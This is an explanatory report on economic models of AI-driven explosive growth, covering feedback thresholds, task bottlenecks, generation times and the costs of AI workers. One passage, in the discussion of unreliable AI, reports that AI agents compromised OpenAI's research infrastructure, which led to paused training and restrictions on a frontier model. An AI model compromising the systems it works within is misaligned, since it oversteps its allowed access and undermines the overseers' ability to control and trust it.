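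The two-sector loop between technology and capital works the same way. Each variable responds only to the other, so one full circuit of the loop takes two steps, and the gain per circuit is the square of the eigenvalue.

Economic output is also part of the feedback loop, because it pays for research and chips. The loop becomes stronger once extra money can buy AI systems that do research.

### The four-term condition

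The full model has four kinds of work: producing goods and services, improving software, improving chips, and all other research. AI takes over a share f of the work that people previously did in each. The amount of AI labour rises by 1% when software efficiency, chip quality or spending on chips rises by 1%.

We can trace what a 1% rise in AI labour eventually does:

- In production, it raises output by fY%, once ordinary capital has grown in line with output.
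- In software research, it improves software by fS·rS%.
- In chip research, it improves chips by fH·rH%.
- In all other research, it improves general technology by fA·rA%. Capital then grows too, so output rises by fA·rA/(1−α)%.

The extra output pays for proportionally more chips. All four effects therefore lead to more AI labour, and they add up. Growth is hyperbolic if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

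The left-hand side is the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix. It is a simple sum because better software, better chips and higher output all feed back through the same quantity of AI labour.

Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research from existing estimates: about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for everything else. If workers receive 60% of income, 0.32 divided by 0.6 is 0.53, and the condition becomes

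fY + fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

If AI takes over the same share of work everywhere, that share must exceed 1/7.53, or 13%. The next table gives the share for other cases. Its last column replaces the 5 for chips with 2.5, the lower value from the previous section.

| Where AI takes over work | Share required | Share required if rH is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 29% |
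| Chip research only | 20% | 40% |
| Everywhere except chip research | 40% | 40% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |

Full automation of software research alone only just reaches the threshold, because rS is about 1. Full automation of production alone does the same.

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total weight, so the surprisingly low figure of 13% depends mostly on one estimate. If software and chips did not improve, AI would have to do 65% of the work in production and other research, close to the 63% that the earlier model of capital and technology requires. Davidson and colleagues find a much lower threshold because the AI workers in their model become cheaper as research advances, and because chip research has historically had very high returns.

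Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in production. The weights above give a ratio of five. A ratio of ten fits a comparison with research outside AI, which has a weight of 0.53.

Automation would speed up growth well before it reached the threshold. When the left-hand side of the condition is 0.6, as it is with 8% automation everywhere, an initial improvement leads to others, and the eventual total is 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5, times the initial one. At 12% automation, the total is about 10 times the initial improvement. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In this model, only five percentage points of automation separate a doubling of growth from growth that accelerates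 without limit, so a small error in measuring automation could completely change the forecast.

### How soon growth would take off

To estimate dates, Davidson and colleagues run a simulation that starts from recent trends in AI progress. It also assumes unrealistically high investment rates, which makes its dates too early. The simulation counts the years until the singularity, so explosive growth would begin somewhat sooner.

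| Share of work that AI takes over | Left-hand side of the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | About 9 |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | About 16 |

The case with the highest total does not take off first. One likely reason is that software already improves quickly, and a better program can run on every chip in use, whereas a better chip design helps only after factories make the new chips. Full automation of software research therefore speeds up the fastest part of the loop.

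The six-year result is less sensitive to the returns to software research than the software-only condition is. With 5% automation everywhere else, the other three terms add up to 0.33, so growth is hyperbolic as long as rS is above 0.67. The lowest central estimate from direct data on software, 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, is above this threshold. The estimate for OpenAI, after allowing for scarce computing power, is only 0.32. At that value, full automation of software research would have to come with more than 10% automation everywhere else for growth to be hyperbolic.

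Davidson and colleagues state several limits to these results, and the most important is the assumed elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. At that elasticity, if AI does 13% of the work, each millionfold increase in AI labour raises the combined output of all tasks about sixfold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally important tasks, no amount of AI labour could raise combined output more than 32% above what people would produce alone.

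If the elasticity is below 1, the weights in the condition therefore shrink as AI labour grows, and the feedback weakens. The same authors find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13% threshold applies to an economy without weak links, and few economists think the actual economy is like that.

They add that physical constraints on building computers could slow the loop. A chip factory takes years to build, and the r of 5 comes from decades in which the industry kept making transistors smaller. If that becomes harder, the largest term in the condition will shrink. Still, halving the weight of chip research would raise the threshold only to 20%, so within the model, the conclusion that partial automation is enough is fairly robust.

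### GATE and the response of investment

People would probably invest more in AI if they expected it to do more work. In the simulation model *GATE*, which Epoch AI published in 2025, an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize the value of present and future consumption. At each date, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on chips and software.

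The central quantity in GATE is effective compute, which is the number of calculations that chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It can be used to train larger AI models, which increases the range of tasks that AI can do, or to run trained models, which supplies more AI workers for those tasks. A model only has to be trained once, however many copies of it are run, but each copy needs computing power for as long as it works.

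Computation for training a model and computation for running it can partly replace each other, because a model often does better when it can use more computation on a problem. In one example, running a model with 100 times as much computation extends its abilities as far as ten times as much training would. Beyond about that range, more computation for running the model doesn't help, and harder tasks require a larger model.

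In the model, the share of tasks automated rises with the logarithm of training computation. If automating every task takes 100,000 times as much computation as automating the first ones, each tenfold increase in training computation automates another fifth of the tasks. The developers acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation full automation requires, although the timing of everything else in the model depends on it.

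Investment cannot respond without limit, because expanding an industry quickly raises its costs. For ordinary capital, the cost of adding an amount I to a stock K is

I + a·I²/(2K)

where a is a length of time. If a is one year, expanding the stock by 20% in a year costs 10% more than the machines themselves, and doubling it in a year costs 50% more. Chips have similar costs, wear out quickly, and eventually run into a limit on how much heat computers can give off. GATE also sets upper limits on the efficiency of chips and software.

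As AI takes over tasks, labour gradually becomes an input that can be accumulated. Growth speeds up during this transition. Once AI can do every task, output rises in proportion to capital and AI labour together, so the economy approaches the steady growth of the AK model.

This levelling off isn't evidence against hyperbolic growth, because GATE's developers excluded such growth in advance. In the model, AI cannot speed up research outside chips and software, and general technology stays constant. The developers explain that including this research would produce hyperbolic growth for many parameter values, which their solution method could not easily handle. They expect their growth estimates to be too low as a result of leaving it out.

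Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The planner counts every benefit of research to society, whereas a company counts only the part it can sell. The planner also knows exactly how automation will proceed. One optional setting in GATE corrects for the first assumption by having the planner treat research as less productive than it is. Another corrects for the second by having the planner consider it possible that automation will stall before AI can do everything, so it generally invests less until it sees automation progress past that point.

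Some of GATE's omissions are harder to correct. It assumes that training data never runs short and that tasks differ only in how much computation they require, with no other distinction between physical tasks, such as repairing a roof, and cognitive ones, such as writing a contract. Robots have so far advanced more slowly than software, so the last physical tasks could take much longer to automate than the model implies. GATE also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so nobody can test its forecasts against what financial markets expect.

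Automation could arrive considerably earlier if investment responded to expected returns instead of following the fixed rates in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. But rising costs of expansion would offset part of this speedup, and private companies would probably invest less than the planner in the GATE model.

### How long one round of improvement takes

Davidson and colleagues' equations treat feedback as continuous, which leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time and argues that it matters more for a singularity than how much each round achieves.

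In Solomonoff's 1985 example, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point infinitely many doublings have taken place.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and the improvements must add up without limit. Shrinking generation times may not meet the first condition. Generations that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to infinity, so they never lead to a singularity, however large the improvements are. The second condition is easy to meet, since even adding the same fixed amount in every generation is enough.

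Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system already needs only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it instructions and tools, but changing only that program would soon stop bringing large gains. Improving training methods takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these times, but each probably has a minimum.

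Suppose every round improves AI by 50%, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum round length, the singularity comes after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after about nine years. AI then improves by 50% every month, or about 130-fold a year. Progress is super-exponential while the rounds get shorter and exponential afterwards, until some other limit slows it.

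Progress stops accelerating in this example partly because every round brings the same percentage gain. Ord finds this assumption plausible, but the research equation implies that the percentage gains grow when r is above 1, because better software provides more AI researchers for each round. In Li and colleagues' version of that equation, with an r of 1.39 and a fixed three-month delay, the growth rate of software eventually doubles about every six months.

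Which outcome is more likely depends on how much adding researchers increases the progress made in one round. If experiments must run one after another, additional researchers soon add little, and Ord's steady rate is the better approximation. If researchers can divide the work, progress can keep accelerating after rounds reach their minimum length.

Generation times also affect how to read the 13% threshold. Chip research has by far the largest weight in the condition, but its rounds are among the slowest, and the economic loop can't respond until new factories and data centres are built. Over a period too short for either to respond, only the software term operates, and close to 100% of software research would have to be automated to meet the condition. Partial automation across the economy could therefore put growth on a hyperbolic path, but the acceleration might be hard to see for years.

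Ord also warns against inferring a singularity from returns measured over a limited range. Whether one occurs depends on the returns at every later level of capability, and an r above 1 today could fall below 1 after another hundredfold improvement. He therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for training new models. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of AI progress each year.

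## Tasks that stay human and the speed of automation, 2019 to 2026

The 13% threshold assumes an economy without weak links, the tasks that hold back all the others. The standard example of a weak link is the O-ring, a rubber seal used in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its O-rings brittle. Michael Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seals in 1993.

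### What free software would be worth

Suppose AI makes a group of tasks free and unlimited, and these tasks account for a share x of all costs. If θ is the elasticity between tasks, then Y^((θ−1)/θ) is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of costs. When θ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the terms for the unlimited tasks fall to zero. What remains is 1−x of the old sum. Solving for output gives

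new output / old output = (1−x)^(θ/(θ−1))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With a θ of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour income, or a third of the economy.

| Elasticity between tasks (θ) | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
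|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

They prefer a θ of 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and θ should be lower still, because those estimates include firms' decisions to automate more tasks when wages rise. Computers' share of total income also suggests a low θ. It rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Conversable Economist reports that Jones's own essay also has a gain of 19%, but from AI replacing half of all inputs, which fits a θ of 0.2.

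The calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise 48% instead of 19%, with a θ of 0.3. If investment also restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would be 2.7 times its starting level. So 19% is a reasonable guess at the immediate effect, but the eventual effect could be far larger, depending on whether office workers can learn to do physical work.

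### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines take over a task at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than a graduate was in 1950. Productivity growth is therefore

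baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

where the baseline combines people's improvement with general gains that affect every task.

To use this equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task, which no official statistics record. They asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches sources and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

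With a θ of 0.3, automation at that pace raises the effectiveness of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. That is slightly more than the growth Jones and Tonetti measured, so the baseline is −0.1%. Overall productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector they studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

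They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, and further improvements would have added little. Productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. In computer manufacturing, stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced later growth by only 20%.

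The 87% is sensitive to both uncertain inputs. With a θ of 0.1, it falls to 57%. If the true pace of automation was half what Deep Research reported, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the growth has to come from something else. The figures have also changed between drafts. In February 2026, Jones and Tonetti put machines at least 5 points ahead, but they were then comparing improvement in machines with improvement in people and general gains combined. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk they gave that month, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The late March draft, which contains the 87% figure, carries a warning that its numbers may change.

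The precise share is based on an AI tool's interpretation of history, which nobody has yet checked against a separate source. It is still plausible that automation mattered a great deal, since farms and factories would look very different without it.

### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend part of their output on research, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, and new ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which leads to more ideas.

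If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per head in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: people keep 3% of tasks forever, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so no one could tell from the coming decades' data which path the economy was on.

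In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* put growth in 2040 at 13% instead of nearly 10%. Actual growth is still about 2%, so the dates are best read as the number of years after such a change begins.

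The two scenarios differ in the strength of the feedback. A 1% rise in output eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas, because r is one third. The effect of ideas on income depends on how much they improve people, plus how much they improve machines times the ratio of capital's share to labour's, about 0.57:

- If history continues, 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95.
- If everything resembles computers, 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06.

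The first total is just below 1, so growth never becomes hyperbolic when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. With population growing 1% a year, growth would still climb towards 0.95/(1−0.95), or 19% a year, over a very long time. A slightly higher estimate of any parameter would push the total above 1. The model establishes more firmly that the acceleration would be slow.

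With a total of 2.06, the growth equation from the first section would put the singularity about 23 years away. The full simulation takes nearly 40. Machines already do most tasks, so making them better at those tasks adds little, and growth depends on how quickly they take over the rest. Once income shares are stable, income per head grows at roughly

people's own improvement + (yearly percentage of remaining human tasks automated)/(1−θ)

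If machines take over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, halving those tasks takes 17 years. For 30% growth with a θ of 0.3, machines would have to take over about 21% of the remaining tasks each year, twelve times the past rate.

### How fast automation has to be

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek argue that complementary tasks need not stop the feedback if automation is fast enough. The key quantity in their condition for hyperbolic growth is the elasticity of effective labour with respect to AI labour, which is the percentage by which effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. Effective labour is the combined work of people and AI.

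Let M be AI labour, L human labour and E effective labour. If all tasks are equally important, AI spreads its labour over a fraction f of them and people spread theirs over the rest, so

E^ρ = f^(1/θ)·M^ρ + (1−f)^(1/θ)·L^ρ, with ρ = (θ−1)/θ

For a given f, the elasticity equals the first term's fraction of the total. It stays constant if the ratio of the two terms does. That ratio is

(f/(1−f))^(1/θ) · (M/L)^(−(1−θ)/θ)

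When the ratio of AI labour to human labour, M/L, rises by 1%, the second factor falls by (1−θ)/θ%. To offset this, f/(1−f) must rise by (1−θ)%. Once f is close to 1, f/(1−f) nearly equals 1/(1−f), so the remaining human tasks must shrink by at least (1−θ)% for each 1% rise in M/L.

As an example, take a θ of 0.5 and let people and AI start with equal amounts of labour and half the tasks each.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Human tasks at the required speed | Effective labour at the required speed | Effective labour without further automation |
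|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 24% | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9% | 60 | 3.96 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 532 | 4.00 |

With automation at the required speed, the elasticity stays at 0.5 throughout. Without further automation, it falls to 0.001 by the last row, and adding AI labour has almost no effect. Automation at half the required speed still gives effective labour of 43 in the last row, so this shortfall weakens the feedback but doesn't end it.

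Past automation met a similar condition. Capital's share of income measures the elasticity of output to ordinary machines, and in Jones and Tonetti's data it rose from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023. Machines became far better and more numerous over that period, but they also took over new tasks quickly enough to keep the share from falling.

But AI labour could grow much faster than ordinary machines ever did. If the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, AI labour would grow about tenfold a year. The condition is easy to meet while AI does few tasks. If it does 1% of them now, it would need to do about 3% after one year. Once AI does most tasks, the same growth in AI labour would require it to take over 68% of the remaining tasks every year if θ is 0.5, and 80% if θ is 0.3. Automation has never been nearly that fast, so this argument works only if AI systems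 become general enough to learn many different jobs at once.

### If people keep some tasks forever

If some tasks always require people, those tasks limit output however many machines there are. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year, so hyperbolic growth could not last.

The ceiling on output might still be high. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, people now do 19% of tasks. If that fell to 5% and stayed there, and everyone moved into those tasks, unlimited machines could raise output about 8.5-fold with a θ of 0.3, enough for eight years of 30% annual growth. If the human share stayed at 10% instead, output could rise only about threefold, enough for four years. So if there were a few tasks that machines could never do, a singularity would be impossible, but a period of explosive growth could still happen.

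### The distribution of difficulty

Whether any tasks stay human depends on how hard the hardest human work is for machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. In their model, the difficulty that machines can handle rises exponentially, so the pace of automation depends on how many tasks lie at each level of difficulty.

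Korinek and Suh compare two kinds of distribution of task difficulty. In the unbounded distribution, some tasks are always too difficult for machines, which take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. With a θ of 0.5, growth stays at about 2%, as in the earlier example of steady automation. In the bounded distribution, there is a hardest task, and machines reach it after 20 years or, in a faster version, after five. Growth then settles at 18% a year, because a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and 10% of capital wears out. The rate rises no further because general technology is fixed. When they let machines do research too, enough automation produces a singularity, under the same condition as in the 2019 model of capital and ideas.

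Growth can also reach 18% a year in the long run without full automation, if machines take over at least 9% of the remaining tasks each year. The 9% is (1−θ) × 18%, which is the same speed condition with capital in place of AI labour.

Korinek and Suh also show that people can stop being a bottleneck while some tasks still need them. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, measured by the work each can do, this happens once machines can do ten elevenths of tasks. The remaining tasks no longer take up everyone's time, so some people do automated tasks alongside machines. As capital keeps accumulating, labour becomes scarce again unless automation continues. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes labour abundant, but a long tail of difficult tasks makes it scarce again after about nine years.

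A good argument for the bounded case is that the human brain performs a finite amount of computation. New occupations don't obviously change this, since even writing instructions for AI systems consists of old operations such as reading, judging and revising. The argument can't be used to predict when machines will reach the bound. Even after a task becomes automatable, people will keep doing it until there are enough chips to run it, and laws or customs can reserve tasks for people indefinitely.

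### Bottlenecks in research

Research also has weak links. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2019 model, applied the idea to research in a 2025 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. According to Jones and Tonetti, the paper starts from each task's share of research costs and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research.

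The formula for free software shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose AI makes half of research, measured by cost, free and unlimited. If θ is 0.5, research input doubles. If r is 0.32, the value for the whole American economy, technology eventually ends up 25% higher than it would have been. If AI did the same for tasks worth 90% of research costs, research input would rise tenfold and technology would roughly double. These gains are large but happen only once, so for research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks, such as running clinical trials or building instruments.

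Bottlenecks slow progress less when r is higher. In software research, with an r of 1, the same tenfold rise in research input would eventually make software ten times as efficient. The main bottleneck there is probably computing power for experiments, which investment can increase.

### Objections to the slow scenario

Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model omits much of what AI optimists expect. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers that accumulate through investment, and letting people and machines do bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines make the remaining human work more productive. Coey also notes that the model's parameters come from decades before recent AI, which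 may have changed how research works.

The last point is hard to answer with historical data. The point about aiming research is weaker, because removing bottlenecks has always been profitable, yet teaching and nursing still resisted automation for decades. AI would have to make removing bottlenecks easier as well as more profitable. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The 13% threshold comes from a model that has such a loop but no weak links. A calibrated model that included both separate AI research and weak links that strongly limit growth would be a better guide than either model.

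Bayesian Investor, a blogger, wrote in July 2026 that θ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor thinks robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person will probably arrive around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth depends on.

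The disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of automation. In the formula for long-run growth, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.5 while machines take over 2% of remaining tasks a year raises growth by only 1.5 percentage points. Raising the automation rate from 2% to 10% adds 10 points. The data behind the slow scenario end between 2017 and 2023, so Bayesian Investor is right that they could not show a recent change in that rate. But the forecast for robots extends rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, and progress on the two has often differed in speed. Jones points out that self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop after an American government competition in 2005.

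Even after machines could do all human work, other weak links would remain, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one. But companies can expand the power supply by building more power stations faster than the population can grow. A shortage that investment can fix delays growth only until the new supply is built.

### Reorganising work around missing tasks

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, each of them essential. The procedure for a task can change, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough and then a satellite-guided tractor. They count a new procedure as an improvement in the machines or people doing the same task.

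Sometimes, though, a new method removes a task altogether. Electric light eliminated the lamplighter's round rather than automating it. In their published instructions for the car industry, Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research only for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. This excludes tasks that firms have since eliminated, so the lists may make production look more rigid than it is. A company built around AI might likewise drop meetings, reports and approvals that exist only because people have to coordinate with each other.

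Reorganisation takes time, however. Jones notes that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. More recently, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Firms that start from scratch could move faster than hospitals, but they would still need permits, customers and suppliers. Political and organisational change can be a weak link too.

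### Whether people will insist on people

Some work may stay human because customers or citizens want it to. Jones suggests that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for positions like those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In one of their simulations, a government slows automation to keep wages growing. Output is only slightly lower at first, but eventually it is a tiny fraction of what full automation could have produced.

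They also give two reasons why these jobs might not last. If AI judges became clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, leaving decisions to people would become harder to defend. And if robots became hard to tell from people, customers who wanted a human might not know whether they were dealing with one.

If the preference does last, it could greatly reduce measured growth. Human services would take a growing share of spending through Baumol's cost disease. If those services made up 60% of spending and did not grow, everything else would have to grow 75% a year for total output to grow 30%. GDP growth could then stay well below the threshold for explosive growth even while the output of factories and chip plants multiplied.

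A preference for services performed by people, such as live music, would not break the feedback between AI, chips and research, because chip production doesn't depend on those services. Keeping tasks human would slow the feedback only if people spent so much on these services that they invested less, or if the law required human decisions in production itself. For example, if a judge had to approve each new power station, that approval would be a weak link for the whole economy.

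## What AI systems would have to do, and how far they do it

After comparing growth models in 2021, Davidson asked how capable AI would have to be to push growth above 30% a year if nothing outside the models, such as regulation, prevented it. Davidson drew three answers from the models and trusted some more than others.

### Three answers from the models

In models with an elasticity of exactly 1, AI has to raise capital's share of income past a tipping point, which is 75% in both production and research if φ is −2. The share was about 40% in the data Davidson used. Davidson gives this answer some weight because such models describe the past century of growth fairly well, but the weight is limited because the tipping point disappears if the elasticity is above or below 1.

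In models where σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, can vary, AI has to raise it above 1. Davidson considers explosive growth plausible if that happens in either production or research, and likely if it happens in both. This answer gets more weight. Its main fault is that it uses a single σ for the whole economy.

Davidson gives most weight to models that divide work into tasks. In these models, growth can reach 30% a year if AI automates tasks very quickly, taking over a large enough fraction of the remaining ones each year, and if investment or improvements in machines keep up. The models don't explain what drives automation, and in the one Davidson relies on, a new task can only reduce output. They also overstate growth by assuming that displaced workers move into the remaining jobs without friction. But they understate it by ignoring that work can be reorganised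 to avoid a task machines can't do.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research, and the adoption of new technology. Adoption matters because an invention doesn't raise output until firms install it and learn to use it.

### A workforce that investment can enlarge

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of investment in AI workers, growth reaches 30% if a system that does one person's work costs no more than

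$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. This gives the earlier limit of about $15,000 at a saving rate of 20%, and about $40,000 at 40%, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached.

Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. It is the price of the computing needed to match a human brain, which they assume performs 10^15 operations a second. The true figure could be ten times higher, and the estimate leaves out robots. They cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot of the kind that does spot welding. In the model, growth is proportional to the saving rate divided by the cost raised to the power 0.7, so it is easy to work out how much these additions would matter:

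| What companies buy | Average cost per AI worker | Growth with a saving rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $15,000 | 30% |
| Computing, and a robot for every second AI worker | $65,000 | 11% |
| Computing, and a robot for every AI worker | $115,000 | 7% |
| Ten times as much computing, no robots | $150,000 | 6% |

Depreciation would lower all these rates. Robots could therefore be well worth buying but still too expensive for explosive growth. Robot prices would probably fall as companies built more of them, though, and the price of computing hardware has halved about every two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of robots among the questions that could change their conclusions.

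They also examined nine counterarguments and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. The most serious are regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and unreliable AI.

On regulation, they point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. Keeping AI out of a country's own hospitals and courtrooms would be easier, because governments already license the people who work there.

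Scarce inputs might keep growth from reaching 30%. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold from the farming era before slow population growth became a bottleneck. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold again. They lower the figure because the obvious candidates have room to expand. Built-up land, for example, covers only about 1.5% of the earth's habitable area.

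Automation might also be slow because the hardest tasks need far more computing or data than the easiest. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that even a slow transition would take only 30 to 40 years. Growth averages 30% if the same rise takes about 35 years, so it would average more than that at the short end of their range and less at the long end. Their better argument is that growth would be uneven. When tasks are complements, automating the last few adds the most output, so growth could be explosive near the end even if the average was lower.

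Finally, companies may be unable to trust AI systems to work without supervision. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks for this reason, and the elasticity between tasks was one third, output could rise eightfold, enough for eight years of 30% growth. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in August it further restricted its most advanced model, Astra. Computing for that class of model fell 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models. The restrictions slowed work on the most advanced model without much reducing total research computing.

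Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating the counterarguments as independent. If large numbers of AI workers are good at solving problems in general, they will help remove several bottlenecks at once. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do most or all work, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonable. Davidson puts it above one third if AI robots can do every job more cheaply than people.

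### What each condition requires

The conditions from the earlier sections translate into six requirements. Different routes to faster growth need different ones:

| What AI would have to do | Where the models need it | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a wide range of tasks | All three of Davidson's answers; the tipping point needs about 63% of human work in both production and research | Feedback within software research |
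| Do physical as well as mental work | σ above 1 throughout the economy; lasting growth when tasks are complements | Feedback within software research |
| Cost less than the wage for the same work | Every route, because firms would otherwise keep hiring people | None |
| Become more numerous when people invest more | Every loop that runs through economic output | Software research on a fixed stock of chips |
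| Do research, including chip design and experiments | Hyperbolic growth | Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% growth with fixed technology |
| Keep taking over the last human tasks | Any economy where the elasticity between tasks is below 1 | Models with an elasticity of 1 or more |

None of these routes requires AI to be a perfect substitute for people. If σ is 2, for example, a firm with enough machines could do without people, but each worker it let go would take more machines to replace than the one before. With perfect substitution, each worker would take the same number of machines to replace. The task models require even less while automation is under way, because people can keep doing some of the work as long as their share of it shrinks fast enough.

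### AI without robots

AI that works only through a computer could write software, design chips, analyse experiments and do much office work, but it could not wire a building or repair the machines in a chip factory. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, AI without robots could take over at most about half of what people do.

In the 2019 model of capital and ideas, with a φ of −2, that would raise capital's exponent in production from one third to two thirds. Even complete automation of research would then only just reach the threshold for accelerating growth, and much research involves physical experiments. The four-term condition is easier to meet, since automating half of production and all of software research gives a sum of 1.5, well above the required 1.

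Both results assume that abundant mental work can make up for scarce physical work. If it can't, output could rise at most 2.7-fold, the figure calculated earlier for free cognitive work, or fourfold if the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 instead of 0.3. At 30% growth a year, output would reach these limits in four or five years. But the gains depend on millions of office workers becoming electricians and carers, which would probably take longer, so growth might never reach 30%.

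The shortage of physical labour would make robots very profitable, and AI could help design them. AI without robots is therefore more likely to bring a large one-off rise in output and a rush to build robots than lasting explosive growth.

### What AI does in AI research

OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed figures on how much AI research AI systems do. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Further figures appear in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

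| Work that researchers gave to agents | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
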